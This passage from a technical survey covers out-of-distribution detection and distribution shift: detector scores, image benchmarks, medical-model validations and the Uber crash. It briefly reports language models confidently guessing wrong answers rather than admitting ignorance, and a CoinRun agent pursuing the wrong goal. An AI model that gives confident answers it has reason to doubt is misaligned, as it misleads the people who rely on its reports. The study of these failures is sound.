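Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector has an FPR95 of 17%. It flags 83 of the unfamiliar inputs, but also 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 86% of its warnings are false alarms.

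### Ways to compute the score

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. A picture that scores 10 for "zebra" and 5 for "horse" therefore gets the same 99.3% confidence as one that scores 3 and −2, although the second matches both classes much less well.

The energy score keeps this information. If zₖ is the score of class k before the softmax, then

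s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy score is 10.007 for the first picture and 3.007 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. But class scores in a ReLU network can grow as an input moves away from the training data, which also raises the energy score.

Distance scores use the network's internal features instead. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f(x) lie from the nearest class mean μₖ, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

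s(x) = −minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. If the variance is 16 in one direction and 1 in another, a picture 4 units from the mean gets a distance of 4²/16 = 1 in the first direction and 4²/1 = 16 in the second, so the same displacement is suspicious only in the second direction.

Developers can also train the classifier on known outliers, which are pictures of none of its classes. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

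loss on familiar pictures + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)]

The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, so training pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities on outliers. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. A test of this method is only meaningful if the outliers in training and testing come from different classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that these classes overlapped in its predecessor, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

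*OpenOOD v1.5* compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' more recent tests, a version of the Mahalanobis distance did best for six of eight classifiers, though only by a small margin.

### When unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood

A seemingly more direct test, which learns P(x) itself and flags inputs with a low value, can miss unfamiliar inputs. Some generative models, which learn to produce images like their training images, can compute this likelihood. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector built on these likelihoods would accept the house numbers more readily.

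A simplified model shows how this can happen. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the model treats each number as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that

log p(x) = −½ Σᵢ xᵢ² + constant

For a typical familiar image, the sum of squares is about 3,072. For a low-contrast image whose values lie half as far from the mean, it is about 768, so its log-likelihood is higher by (3,072 − 768) / 2 = 1,152. A blank image, with every value at 0, has the highest likelihood.

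However, the model would almost never produce a blank image. The sum of squares for the images it produces is nearly always within a few hundred of 3,072. Each of these images is less likely than the blank one, but there are so many of them that together they account for almost all the probability. The house numbers resemble the low-contrast image because their pixel values have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less.

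One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. In the simplified model, this would catch the low-contrast image but not an unfamiliar image whose squared values added up to 3,072. Another remedy is to compare the likelihood with that from a second model that captures only general properties, such as smoothness.

### Near and far inputs

*OpenOOD* (2022) calls an unfamiliar input "near" if only its class is new and "far" if the style of image is also obviously different. For a classifier trained on daytime photographs of horses and tigers, a daytime zebra is near and an infrared zebra is far. The infrared zebra is harder to classify but may be easier to detect as unfamiliar, because a detector can respond to the change in style.

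Rozumnyi and colleagues wanted a near test with no change of style, so they looked for mistakes in ImageNet. Other researchers had rechecked its 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a label from the 1,000 classes. Annotators re-examined these and found 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The original ImageNet checkers had accepted these pictures, so most are easy to confuse with a known class.

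The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of their classifiers, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each set.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Group in *OpenOOD v1.5* | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
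| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The classifier detects plants almost perfectly but accepts nearly two-thirds of the mislabelled ImageNet pictures. Better networks help only a little. On these pictures, an older ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80.2%, and the best of the eight classifiers, with 6.7 billion parameters, had 64.4%.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because a user can't pick the best detector for inputs that haven't arrived yet. But some are also pessimistic, because Textures and SSB-hard contain some pictures of ImageNet's own classes, and the test counts correctly accepting them as an error. The near and far groups are less informative than they sound, because *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted its ImageNet test sets by how well detectors performed on them, which makes the near sets harder by construction.

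Detectors that work on photographs may not work on other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Even with the best distance-based detector chosen for each setting, the average AUROC was only 0.553. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining with perfect knowledge of which predictions were unreliable.

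*OpenOOD v1.5* counts pictures of a familiar class in an unfamiliar style as in-distribution, and found that including them made detection much harder for all current methods. A detector that responds to style will flag an infrared picture of a horse. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but the warning is useful if the classifier can't recognise horses in infrared.

### Detectors that need only names, or a few pictures

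A CLIP-based detector doesn't need any labelled pictures. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares a picture with the names of the known classes and uses the highest probability as the score:

s(x) = max_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) / Σⱼ exp(h(x)·tⱼ / τ)

Here h(x) is the picture's embedding, t_c is the embedding of class name c, and τ is the temperature. If "zebra" and "horse" were the only names and τ were 0.01, the earlier picture of a bicycle, with similarities of 0.15 and 0.10, would score 99.3%.

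One remedy, called NegLabel, is to add names of things outside the known classes and measure what share of the total goes to the known names:

s(x) = Σ_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) / [Σ_c exp(h(x)·t_c / τ) + Σₘ exp(h(x)·nₘ / τ)]

Here nₘ is the embedding of an added name. If the list includes "bicycle" and the picture's similarity to it is 0.28, the score drops from certain acceptance to about e⁻¹³, or 0.0002%.

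The choice of added names matters a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight zero-shot models on their 655 pictures.

| Names available to the detector | Average FPR95 | Best model's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Plus 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Plus about 20 lookalikes per known class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
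| Plus the true names of the unfamiliar classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The last row shows that the embeddings already separate most of the unfamiliar pictures from the known classes when the true names are supplied. Nobody has those names in advance, so a usable detector still needs a good enough list. The dictionary words helped little because the method picks words that are far from every known class, but these pictures show things that are close to one.

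A few labelled pictures can also improve a CLIP-based detector. LoCoOp, which Miyai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a prompt from these pictures, as CoOp does, and also takes its examples of outliers from them. It compares each patch of a picture with the class names. If the correct class isn't among the closest matches, the patch is probably background. In a photograph of a horse in a field, for example, patches of grass and fence posts can serve as examples of things that are not horses. Training spreads the predictions for these patches as evenly as possible across the classes. Miyai and colleagues reported that LoCoOp beat existing zero-shot and fully supervised detectors on ImageNet benchmarks with just one labelled picture per class. NegPrompt, a successor from 2024, uses pictures of the known classes to learn prompts for what each class is not.

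These outliers come from the same photographs as the familiar examples, so they give the detector little information about other kinds of image. Grass photographed in daylight won't help it recognise that an infrared picture is unusual.

### Accepting a new class or flagging it

Given a picture of a new class, such as a zebra, a zero-shot classifier should name it, while an OOD detector should flag it. With CLIP, the correct response depends on the user's list of class names. The detector should flag the picture if "zebra" isn't on the list and accept it once the user adds the word, even though neither the model nor its training data has changed.

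A detector like MCM therefore tests whether a picture matches the user's list, not whether the picture is unfamiliar to the model.

| | Name is on the list | Name is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **CLIP's training covered such pictures** | Classify | Flag, and perhaps add the name |
| **CLIP's training did not cover them** | Flag, because the answer is unreliable | Flag |

Detectors based on names are designed for the right-hand column. The dangerous cell is the bottom left one, which would contain an infrared horse if CLIP had never trained on infrared pictures. Because "horse" is on the list of names, the list gives no sign of a problem.

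The two methods can also work in sequence. A detector flags the zebra, a person supplies its name or a few labelled pictures, and the system can then classify the next zebra. The near-success with the true names also implies this, since a model that has the right name for an unfamiliar class could often classify it.

### Coverage and estimates of uncertainty

A system can also try to predict whether its answer is wrong, whatever the cause. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network to CLIP for this purpose. The network receives the embeddings of the picture and of the name CLIP chose, along with a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate names, and it learns from examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers. The weighted average helps it detect close alternatives, as when CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high confidence.

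In their tests, how well MCM separated right from wrong answers depended heavily on the model already being accurate. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP has high accuracy, MCM's AUROC was 89.9%. On satellite images, where CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time and users most needed a warning, the AUROC was 64.1%.

Lafon and colleagues then tested whether the added network does better when its own pretraining covers the target classes. They pretrained one version on 12 million general web pictures and another on the combined training sets of the 12 test datasets. Their FPR95 measures errors in telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and lower is still better.

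| Test dataset | MCM | General web pictures | Target datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 63.3% | 67.4% | 36.2% |
| Flowers | 68.0% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pets | 59.9% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Satellite images | 87.6% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| **Average of all 12** | 70.5% | 68.6% | 63.1% |

Coverage improved the average result, but results got worse on four of the 12 datasets. The targeted pretraining also used pictures from the same collections as the tests, so part of the gain may come from familiar styles rather than familiar classes. CLIP itself stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show what broader coverage in CLIP's pretraining would do.

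A few examples from the new setting helped most when the image style had changed. After training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the added network had an FPR95 of 73.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly worse than MCM's 70.9%. Five labelled sketches per class lowered the network's FPR95 to 54.4%. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, five examples per class lowered it only from 54.8% to 52.7%.

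### When language models guess

Language models can say that they don't know an answer, so testers can measure how often they guess instead. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions with open answers, and models can't use tools. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

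| Model | Reported in 2026 | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Argon gave fewer wrong answers, about 2% of its responses, but it answered 48% of questions correctly.

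*AA-Omniscience* (2025) originally reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. These aren't directly comparable with the 2026 rates because the firm has since replaced some of the questions. A more capable model can guess more, as the 2026 rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Admitting ignorance is a different task from detecting an OOD input. A model may be unable to say where a minor politician was born, even though the question is ordinary in wording and subject and the answer may have been in its training data. It may also correctly solve a sum in an unusual number base, even if the problem is unlike anything in that data. A low guessing rate is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise an unfamiliar kind of task.

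The rate also does not show whether a model that guesses lacks a signal that it is likely to be wrong, or has one and answers anyway. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an experiment with 15 language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, so a stated probability of 90% did not mean that they were right 90% of the time. But their right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than their wrong ones, and more so in more capable models. A model that always gave 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but it could avoid every mistake by declining to answer below a threshold of 85%, with no change to its probabilities.

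### What to do after detection

In some unfamiliar situations, the training data doesn't determine what a system should do. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops and then finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's training. Plaut proposes that the agent should ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives. If nobody can help, it should abstain or switch to a fallback that people know to be safe. Doing nothing is often safe, but a car on a motorway would need a different fallback.

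*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Plaut, 2024) tested this with CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Asking a mentor for help consistently improved the agent's results. But with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The internal state apparently didn't represent the coin at all, so a detector that used it couldn't detect that the coin had moved.

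In a later version, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when its confidence in its next move was low, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Several more sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than choosing at random which levels to ask in. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. This rule would be much less useful if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

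Plaut and colleagues used the prompt to give language-model agents, which use tools such as web browsers, an option to quit. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit in certain situations, such as when you can't rule out harm | +0.40 | −0.03 |

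The detailed instruction improved safety far more than it reduced helpfulness. But the experiment had no comparison prompt that mentioned safety without offering a way to quit, so the improvement may come from the reminder to be careful.

Suppose an agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one with a permanently good outcome and the other with a permanently bad one. It can't learn which is which by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues proved that a cautious agent can avoid this problem if it has a mentor and what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and over time its performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer. Each answer works like a labelled example in a support set, but it comes from the kind of situation that training left out.

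Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a related result for an agent with no mentor. Abstaining earns the agent nothing, while acting can earn a reward or cause a large loss. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from familiar situations. For example, if acting in a fully familiar situation earns 1 and the reward can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, acting is safe up to a distance of 2. The agent explores cautiously outward from familiar situations and abstains when a situation is too far from them.

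Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. To the CoinRun agent, a level with the coin in a new place may have looked no different from its training levels.

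## Observations of systems in use

Researchers running an experiment can choose how the test inputs differ from the training data, but a hospital that installs a prediction model gets whatever differences come with its patients, equipment and staff. Medicine has the best record of how models perform under such differences, because hospitals eventually learn which patients fell ill or died and can compare this with the model's predictions. An external validation tests a model at a hospital that did not supply its training data. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it.

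### A sepsis predictor in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent tests found AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

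Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one reason was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so antibiotic use is a kind of shortcut feature that depends on prescribing habits, which can differ between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Version 2 issued the alerts, while version 1 scored the same patients in the background.

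| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits that involved sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score (0–100) at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local fine-tuning, because version 2 is also a different type of model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), version 2 also learns from cases that meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues used to judge both versions. All four health systems had fine-tuned version 2 on their own records, so the results don't indicate how well it would work at a hospital that had not.

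The third row of the table shows why hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. Michigan caught 60% of its cases by flagging scores of 14 or more, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. In 1,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 18 involve sepsis. The model flags 11 of these and about 39 of the other 982, so roughly one flag in five is correct. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, with 64 cases per 1,000 visits, the same model would flag about 38 cases and 37 other visits, and half of its flags would be correct. This difference in how common the disease is is an example of label shift, which the AUROC does not reflect.

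A model with a high AUROC can also create a heavy workload for staff. The model updates its scores every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who went on to meet the sepsis criteria within four hours. The figures exclude the 10% to 30% of cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. But for the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the site.

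### Maternal risk in three Nigerian hospitals

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Its developers trained it on public datasets from Asia, and researchers then ran it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

| Measure | Original data | Nigerian records |
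|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| High-risk women identified, with 20% of low-risk women flagged by mistake | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Average gap between predicted and actual risk | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |

The model performed worse than its average among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. In this group, its AUROC was 0.581, and it flagged two-thirds of the low-risk women as high-risk. The group is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have done no better than chance.

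A difference in how common high-risk pregnancies are could explain part of the gap between predicted and actual risk, but not the lower AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common they are. Something else must have differed, such as the women's health, how staff took measurements or the standard for calling a pregnancy high-risk.

Training data also affected performance. On the Nigerian records, models trained on one public collection reached 0.920, while models trained on another reached 0.816. The difficulty of the test records can't explain this gap, because both groups were tested on the same records. A hospital buying one of these models could not have told from the model's original score whether it came from the stronger or the weaker group.

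### How large the drop usually is

Reviews of other medical models mostly find smaller drops. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 28 studies, covering 60,796 patients, of models that predict a dangerous fall in body temperature during surgery. The combined score, on a scale equivalent to AUROC, was 0.84 on patients from the original sources and 0.76 elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), the average drop was 0.12.

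Some models perform about as well on data from new sources as on their training data. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026) describes a model of lung cancer deaths that scored 0.769 on its training data and 0.753 when the researchers held out each of four hospitals in turn. All four are in the same city, which probably helped. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of models for an eye cancer, found three studies with external tests. One model's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, and the scores of the other two barely changed.

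Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't improve it, so the rise to 0.931 suggests that the new patients were easier to tell apart. Some of the drops elsewhere may likewise come from patients who were harder to tell apart. A model trained at the new hospital would be a fairer comparison, as with the tissue slides in WILDS, but many hospitals lack the data to train one.

Even a clear drop in performance seldom has a single identifiable cause. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* (2026) reports that two models for classifying breast tissue images lost 0.107 and 0.080 in AUROC at a new institution. The new slides differed in scanner, staining and labelling rules. The paper acknowledges that its test can't separate these causes. The test also covered only 22 patients.

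These figures don't establish a failure rate for medical AI either. Only a third of the kidney studies included an external test, and nobody knows how the other models would have done. Developers may avoid tests they expect to fail, and hospitals may stop using a bad model without publishing anything. But a dramatic failure is easier to publish than an uneventful success, so the published average could be too high or too low.

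### Patients, equipment and recording habits

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, came closer to separating the causes. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to train a network that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks. They then used a statistical test to decide whether the network's outputs for different groups of patients came from different distributions. The test can be run before the patients' outcomes are known.

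| Change | Did the test detect a shift? | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment:** two hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage | No | None reported |
| **Recording habits:** one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests | Yes | Fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease |
| **Patients and setting:** a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones | Yes | Fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |

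A change in how often doctors ordered a test mattered more than new equipment. When a result is missing, the system substitutes one from another day of the patient's stay, so if doctors order fewer tests, the network receives different inputs even when the patients are just as ill as before.

Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but Subasri and colleagues found a shift in the other direction. They found no overall shift during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a test on 14-day windows detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, that averaging over a longer period had hidden. Their method relies on the network's outputs, so it could miss a change in the right answers that leaves those outputs the same, for example if a new treatment saved patients who would previously have died.

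Differences in equipment can cause serious problems. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, summarises a test of models that grade prostate cancer from MRI scans. On scans from sources left out of training, models trained in the standard way had an AUROC of 0.613, and the best of six methods designed to handle equipment differences had 0.678.

In Toronto, training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. But fine-tuning on more and more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic ones. Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after each detected shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. The maximum AUROC is 1, so the model without updates would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower. Nothing else in their results suggests such a large drop, and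 the figure may be an error.

### Adapting a model with a few local patients

Hospitals often have too few labelled patients for this kind of retraining. In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what can be done with only a few. They took a network pretrained on bedside-monitor signals from one hospital's intensive care unit and adapted it to a new task at another hospital, predicting events such as dangerous heart rhythms.

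In the main test, each task had 64 labelled patients, half of whom had the event. A second test, on a different dataset, had only one to six patients with the event. The table gives the average AUROC over six tasks in each test.

| Method | 32 patients with the event | 1 to 6 patients with the event |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network with a new classifier on top | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.655 | 0.560 |
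| Best of the other published methods | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| AutoAdapt | 0.701 | 0.877 |

Fine-tuning the network helped considerably when there were 32 examples of the event. The frozen network was only slightly better than guessing, so its features apparently didn't separate these patients well. With six or fewer examples, fine-tuning did no better than keeping the network frozen.

AutoAdapt chooses which pretrained version to start from, how many weights to change, how to use the patients' data, and whether to include their health records. It tries many combinations on part of the small group, checks each on the patients it held back, and averages the predictions of the promising ones. If there is too little evidence, it uses a default. Its score of 0.701 may be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues developed the method on this dataset. The method also used health records in four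 of the six tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

The score of 0.877 needs more caution. No other method exceeded 0.585, and it is strange for a method to do so much better with six examples than with 32, even on different tasks. In a separate experiment, AutoAdapt always fell back on its default when it had only one patient with the event. Yet it scored 0.847 at predicting deaths, where it had one or two such patients and the best rival reached 0.685. This dataset was also used in developing the method. Another team would need to reproduce the result before a hospital relied on it.

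If 3.5% of patients develop a condition, as with sepsis at Emory, a hospital would have to label about 900 patients to get even 32 examples of it.

### Recognising pills in cluttered photographs

Programs that recognise pills could help patients avoid taking the wrong medicine, but people often keep several kinds together in one box. Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, tested whether a few labelled examples prepare a model for such mixtures. They trained one version on photographs of single pills and another on photographs of several pills together. Then they fine-tuned both versions on five new kinds of pill, using one, five or ten labelled examples of each kind.

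The table shows how often the models correctly classified pills in 133 photographs where pills overlapped.

| Examples of each new pill | Trained on single pills | Trained on several pills together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 74.0% |

The kind of photograph used in the original training mattered more than extra examples. The model trained on realistic scenes did better with one example of each new pill than the model trained on single pills did with five, even though it had learned from only 32 kinds of pill, compared with 196. Most errors were failures to find a pill. With one example, the model trained on single pills missed 82% of pills, and the model trained on realistic scenes missed 51%.

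Chu and colleagues also report one-shot accuracy of about 99% for both models outside the overlap test. That figure is an average over the last 500 rounds of fine-tuning, so it may measure how well the models fit their few labelled examples. Accuracy also fell slightly as the number of examples rose, as one would expect if it measured fit, because ten pictures are harder to fit than one.

Overlapping pills are a covariate shift. The few-shot examples supply the new names, but the model also has to separate one pill from another, and it learns much of that skill before it sees those examples.

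### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Outside medicine, some of the most detailed evidence comes from accident investigations. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing in front of the car.

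The Board also found that the system's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The scene was therefore unfamiliar partly because of an assumption the system's designers had made, and more training pictures of pedestrians might not have fixed the problem. The software was only one cause of the crash. The Board said the probable cause was that the safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

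Investigators could use the car's logs to follow the failure almost moment by moment, which isn't possible with a drop in AUROC at a hospital. But a single crash doesn't show how often such failures happen. Estimating that would require counting the similar crossings that test cars handled safely, which don't lead to investigations.
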